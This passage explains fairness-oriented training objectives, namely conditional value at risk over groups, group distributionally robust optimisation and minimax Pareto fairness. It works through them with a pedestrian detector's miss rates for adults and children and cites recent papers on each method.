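The measure that Williamson and Menon develop in most detail is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss of the worst-off share of people. Each person counts as having their group's average loss. If L is that loss, and the worst-off share is 1 − α, then

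CVaR = the lowest value, over all ρ, of ρ + E[max(L − ρ, 0)] / (1 − α)

For the worst 20% under version A, α is 0.8 and the best choice of ρ is 2%. Only children, who make up 10% of encounters, exceed ρ, and they exceed it by 4 points. The result is 2% + (0.1 × 4%) / 0.2 = 4%. This is the average over the worst-off 20%, which consists of all the children, at 6%, and an equal number of adults, at 2%.

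| Worst-off share | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.4% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

Versions B and C tie at 20%. A developer who looks at a smaller share of people will prefer B, and one who looks at a larger share will prefer C. Williamson and Menon connect one extreme, minimising the average, to John Harsanyi's impartial observer, and the other, minimising the worst group's loss, to John Rawls's maximin principle.

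The user has to choose α, the groups and how much each group counts. If adults and children count equally, despite being 90% and 10% of encounters, the worst-off 20% are all children. The results are then 6%, 3% and 5%, and the tie becomes a win for version B.

Williamson and Menon prove that minimising CVaR is a convex problem if the original loss is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best answer. The loss is convex for the linear models in their experiments, but not for modern pedestrian detectors, which are neural networks, so training them may stop at a worse answer.

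A low CVaR on the training data also doesn't guarantee a low one on the road. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) puts confidence bounds on CVaR for each group separately, and *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) bounds how much a measure of this kind can worsen on new data. Both results assume that the new data resemble the training data.

Other recent work changes how the groups' losses are combined. *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) describes a measure that penalises a group's loss only when it is above the average. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems* (2026) applies related measures to problems with several groups and several possible labels.

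### Distributionally robust training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, and the average depends on how many people of each kind the data happen to include. Distributionally robust training minimises the worst loss over a set of possible populations. In the most common version, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), these are all the possible mixtures of known groups:

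minimise over models f: the maximum over weights q of (sum over groups g of q_g × L_g(f))

Here L_g is the expected loss in group g, and the weights q_g add up to 1. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains that the worst mixture puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore minimises the worst group's loss, as CVaR does when it covers a small enough share of people.

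The method protects against changes in the proportion of children among the pedestrians encountered. If the fleet starts working near schools and children become 60% of encounters, version C's average miss rate rises from 1.4% to 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%, while version B's stays at 3%. B has the lower average whenever children are more than half of encounters, and its average never exceeds 3%, whatever the mix of adults and children.

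In practice, training alternates between adjusting the model and adjusting the weights. Suppose adults and children start with equal weights, and the algorithm doubles a group's weight for every 2 points by which its loss exceeds the other group's. With version A's losses of 2% for adults and 6% for children, children's weight becomes four times adults', or 80% of the total. Training then adjusts the model mainly to reduce the loss on children, and the process repeats. Training uses a smooth loss in place of the miss rate because small adjustments to a model often leave the number of misses unchanged, which gives no indication of how to improve it.

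Developers must also choose how quickly the weights should change. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes a setting that controls how unequal the weights can become, and an approach that adapts the process during training.

Worst-group training can harm adults without helping children. Suppose no available model misses fewer than 5% of children, perhaps because they are small and often hidden behind parked cars. Group DRO would rank version C equal to a model that missed 5% of both groups. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) avoids this by considering only models in which no group could do better without another doing worse. Among these, it picks the one with the lowest worst-group loss, without forcing the losses to be equal when that wouldn't help the disadvantaged group.

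The user has to name the groups, and the method protects only those. A detector trained to be robust for adults and children could still miss many wheelchair users. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026), which adapts the method to protect the privacy of people in the data, notes that group labels are necessary only during training. Someone therefore has to label the children in the training images, but not in the images the finished detector processes.

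The protection against new mixtures holds only if the distribution within each group stays the same. If children start wearing dark winter coats, the detector may miss more than 3% of them even though the share of children hasn't changed. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) extends the method to cases where each group's distribution is uncertain. The developer could then prepare for some change in how children look, but would have to decide how much. Preparing for a larger change usually makes the detector less accurate under ordinary conditions, and the guarantee still doesn't cover changes beyond the chosen limit.
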